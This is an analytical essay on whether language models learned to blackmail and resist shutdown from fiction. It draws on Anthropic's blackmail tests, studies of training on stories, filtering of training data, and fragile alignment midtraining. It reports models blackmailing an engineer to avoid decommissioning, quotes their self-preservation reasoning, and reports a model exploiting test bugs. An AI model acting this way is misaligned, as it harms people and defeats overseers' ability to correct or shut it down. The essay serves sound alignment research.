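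These experiments show that fiction can improve a model, but they don't test whether fiction had made it worse in the first place. According to the post, the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but Anthropic did not train a Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still blackmail Kyle.

The success of the stories doesn't settle what caused the misbehaviour, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The same post reports that 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour, from an average of 22% across three tests to about 1%. That doesn't show that Claude resorted to blackmail because it had seen too few such conversations.

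The evidence against the other two explanations is also incomplete. Kutasov's team argues that if later training had caused the blackmail, more of it should have made behaviour worse, and in their runs behaviour improved. But those runs used only exercises that target harmlessness, so they provide some evidence about whether harmlessness training was at fault and much weaker evidence about whether training in other skills was.

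Anthropic's announcement on X was less careful than its technical post. In it, the company said it believed the cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* objected that the company was blaming everyone else's writing and that avoiding such traps is its job. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, reports that Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and added, "Maybe me too." The joke is fair to the announcement, since "internet text" includes sober warnings about AI as well as novels.

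### Prediction or imitation

The models that blackmailed Kyle behaved much like HAL in *2001* when he faced disconnection. Clarke's work was probably in their training text, so they may have learned this behaviour from it. In that case, his story helped cause the behaviour it appears to have predicted.

Turner has noticed that many kinds of model misbehaviour closely match what people had already described online. Transformer gives three possible reasons: the writers were right, the writing caused the behaviour, or researchers find only what they are looking for. The third is a real possibility with the blackmail tests, since the model could threaten to expose an affair only because Anthropic had written one into the e-mails.

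A little arithmetic shows how much imitation weakens the evidence. Suppose a theory holds that capable systems with goals will resist being switched off, and that if the theory is true, a model will resist in 80% of tests. If the theory is false, a model that has never met a rogue machine in its training text might resist in 5% of tests, while one trained on thousands of such stories might resist in 60%. (All three figures are invented.) Seeing a model resist then multiplies the odds on the theory by

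0.80 / 0.05 = 16 for the model without the stories, and 0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.3 for the model with them.

The first result provides four bits of evidence and the second less than half a bit. By the same reasoning, showing that a model imitates HAL doesn't by itself refute the theory, because the model might have been harmful anyway, and the danger to Kyle is the same in either case.

Researchers could tell the two apart by training otherwise identical models with and without stories about rebellious machines. They would keep technical writing about AI in both sets of text and repeat each run several times. They would then test each model in one situation where being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal, and another where shutdown would make no difference, for instance because another system would finish the job just as well.

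| | Shutdown would defeat the goal | Shutdown would make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the stories | Both theories predict resistance | Only imitation predicts resistance |
| Trained without them | Only the goal theory predicts resistance | Neither predicts resistance |

The two cells where the theories disagree would be the informative ones. Both theories might be partly right, in which case the experiment would show how much each explains.

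Researchers could also test for imitation using behaviour that serves no goal. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used this method with stories about people. In one set, helpful characters start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something. In another, dismissive characters talk about crows. After training on both, the assistant tended to respond to such instructions by talking about bees, as the characters it most resembled did. Researchers could write similar stories in which machines facing shutdown begin to discuss bees. If a model then did so when threatened with shutdown, it must have learned this from the stories, since talking about bees doesn't keep a computer running.

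It would be much harder to find out what a model would do if it had never read about anything that wanted to survive. Removing HAL from the training text would still leave the man in the desert, along with every novel in which an employee learns a secret about the boss who is about to fire him. If a model trained without stories about rebellious machines still resisted shutdown, it might be imitating people. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying systems that learn only from rewards in a simple simulated world, without any text. If such a system learned to block its own off switch, stories could not be the cause. But that result would not show how much of Claude's behaviour came from stories.

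### Self-preservation without stories

A science fiction writer commenting on Transformer's article rejected the idea that AIs learn to misbehave from stories. The writer argued that AIs misbehave in both fiction and reality because misbehaving serves their goals. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation (the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom described), so removing such stories from its training data won't help.

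The models' written reasoning seems to support this. In one of the blackmail tests, a model whose goal was to serve American interests wrote that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so", and concluded that it should use what it knew about Kyle's affair. This reasoning follows Bostrom's argument, in an office setting. Anthropic's original account likewise attributed the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning".

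A model can learn arguments from text as easily as plots. Bostrom's papers are online, and fictional machines often explain themselves at length before they do harm. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model worked out for itself that survival was useful or repeated what a character in its position would say.

A second transcript in the technical post is a bigger problem for the objection. After training on the advice conversations, a model faced the same kind of situation with the same goal. It considered blackmail and noted that the decommissioning conflicted with its goal, but decided to comply because the company had made the decision legitimately. So a goal can give a model a reason to survive, but other things the model has learned to value can outweigh that reason. Bostrom could accept this, since he never claimed that survival must outweigh everything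 else an agent cares about.

The objection is still right that removing the stories would not remove the reason to survive. That reason may matter more as developers reward models for finishing long tasks, and Kutasov and colleagues say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't need a fictional example to exploit bugs in METR's tests, although text it was trained on may have contributed. Transformer cites preliminary work at Anthropic in which training a model on documents about reward hacking, or getting the reward without doing the task, made it do more of it.

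### Filter, label or add

Developers who want to act before anyone settles the question have three main options. They can filter out text about AI villains, including fiction, research papers and news reports. They can keep this text but label it as bad, so that the model learns about the behaviour and learns not to copy it. Or they can add text about AIs that behave well. *AI 2027* suggests giving a model a million stories of this kind, and one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an "AI fiction publishing house".

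Filtering looks like the weakest of the three ways to improve a model's character. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, removing discussion of AI helped less than adding good examples. After further training, the model made misaligned choices 7% of the time with both methods and 9% with the good examples alone. A capable model will also know what bad behaviour looks like, whatever its developers remove. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action 99% of the time when the team told it to answer as a misaligned AI would, and under 1% of the time when told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

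Removing machine villains would also leave the human ones. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, only 100 of the 6,000 training stories featured a human adviser who is helpful until someone insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. None of the 6,000 stories contained an AI. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. If assistants learn most from characters who resemble them, developers might do better to worry about competent, polite advisers who hold grudges than about characters like the Terminator.

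Filtering makes more sense for a narrower purpose. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues for removing discussions of the security measures that developers use against misbehaving models, because a model that had to work out for itself how to get round them would be more likely to make a mistake and get caught. This argument doesn't depend on imitation, since those discussions would help a misbehaving model whatever had caused it to misbehave.

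Adding good examples has the best evidence behind it, but the effect can be fragile. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter that puts fairness before profit in choosing crews for trading ships. They then gave it 8,192 practice decisions in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with just 164 of the practice decisions changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

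Kutasov's team found that the benefits of their documents lasted, but their later training taught the same values as the documents. A company that trains its model on stories about honest machines and then rewards it for closing sales would be closer to the second experiment. The company might not notice the difference by talking to the model, because in conversation the model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the one that followed it.
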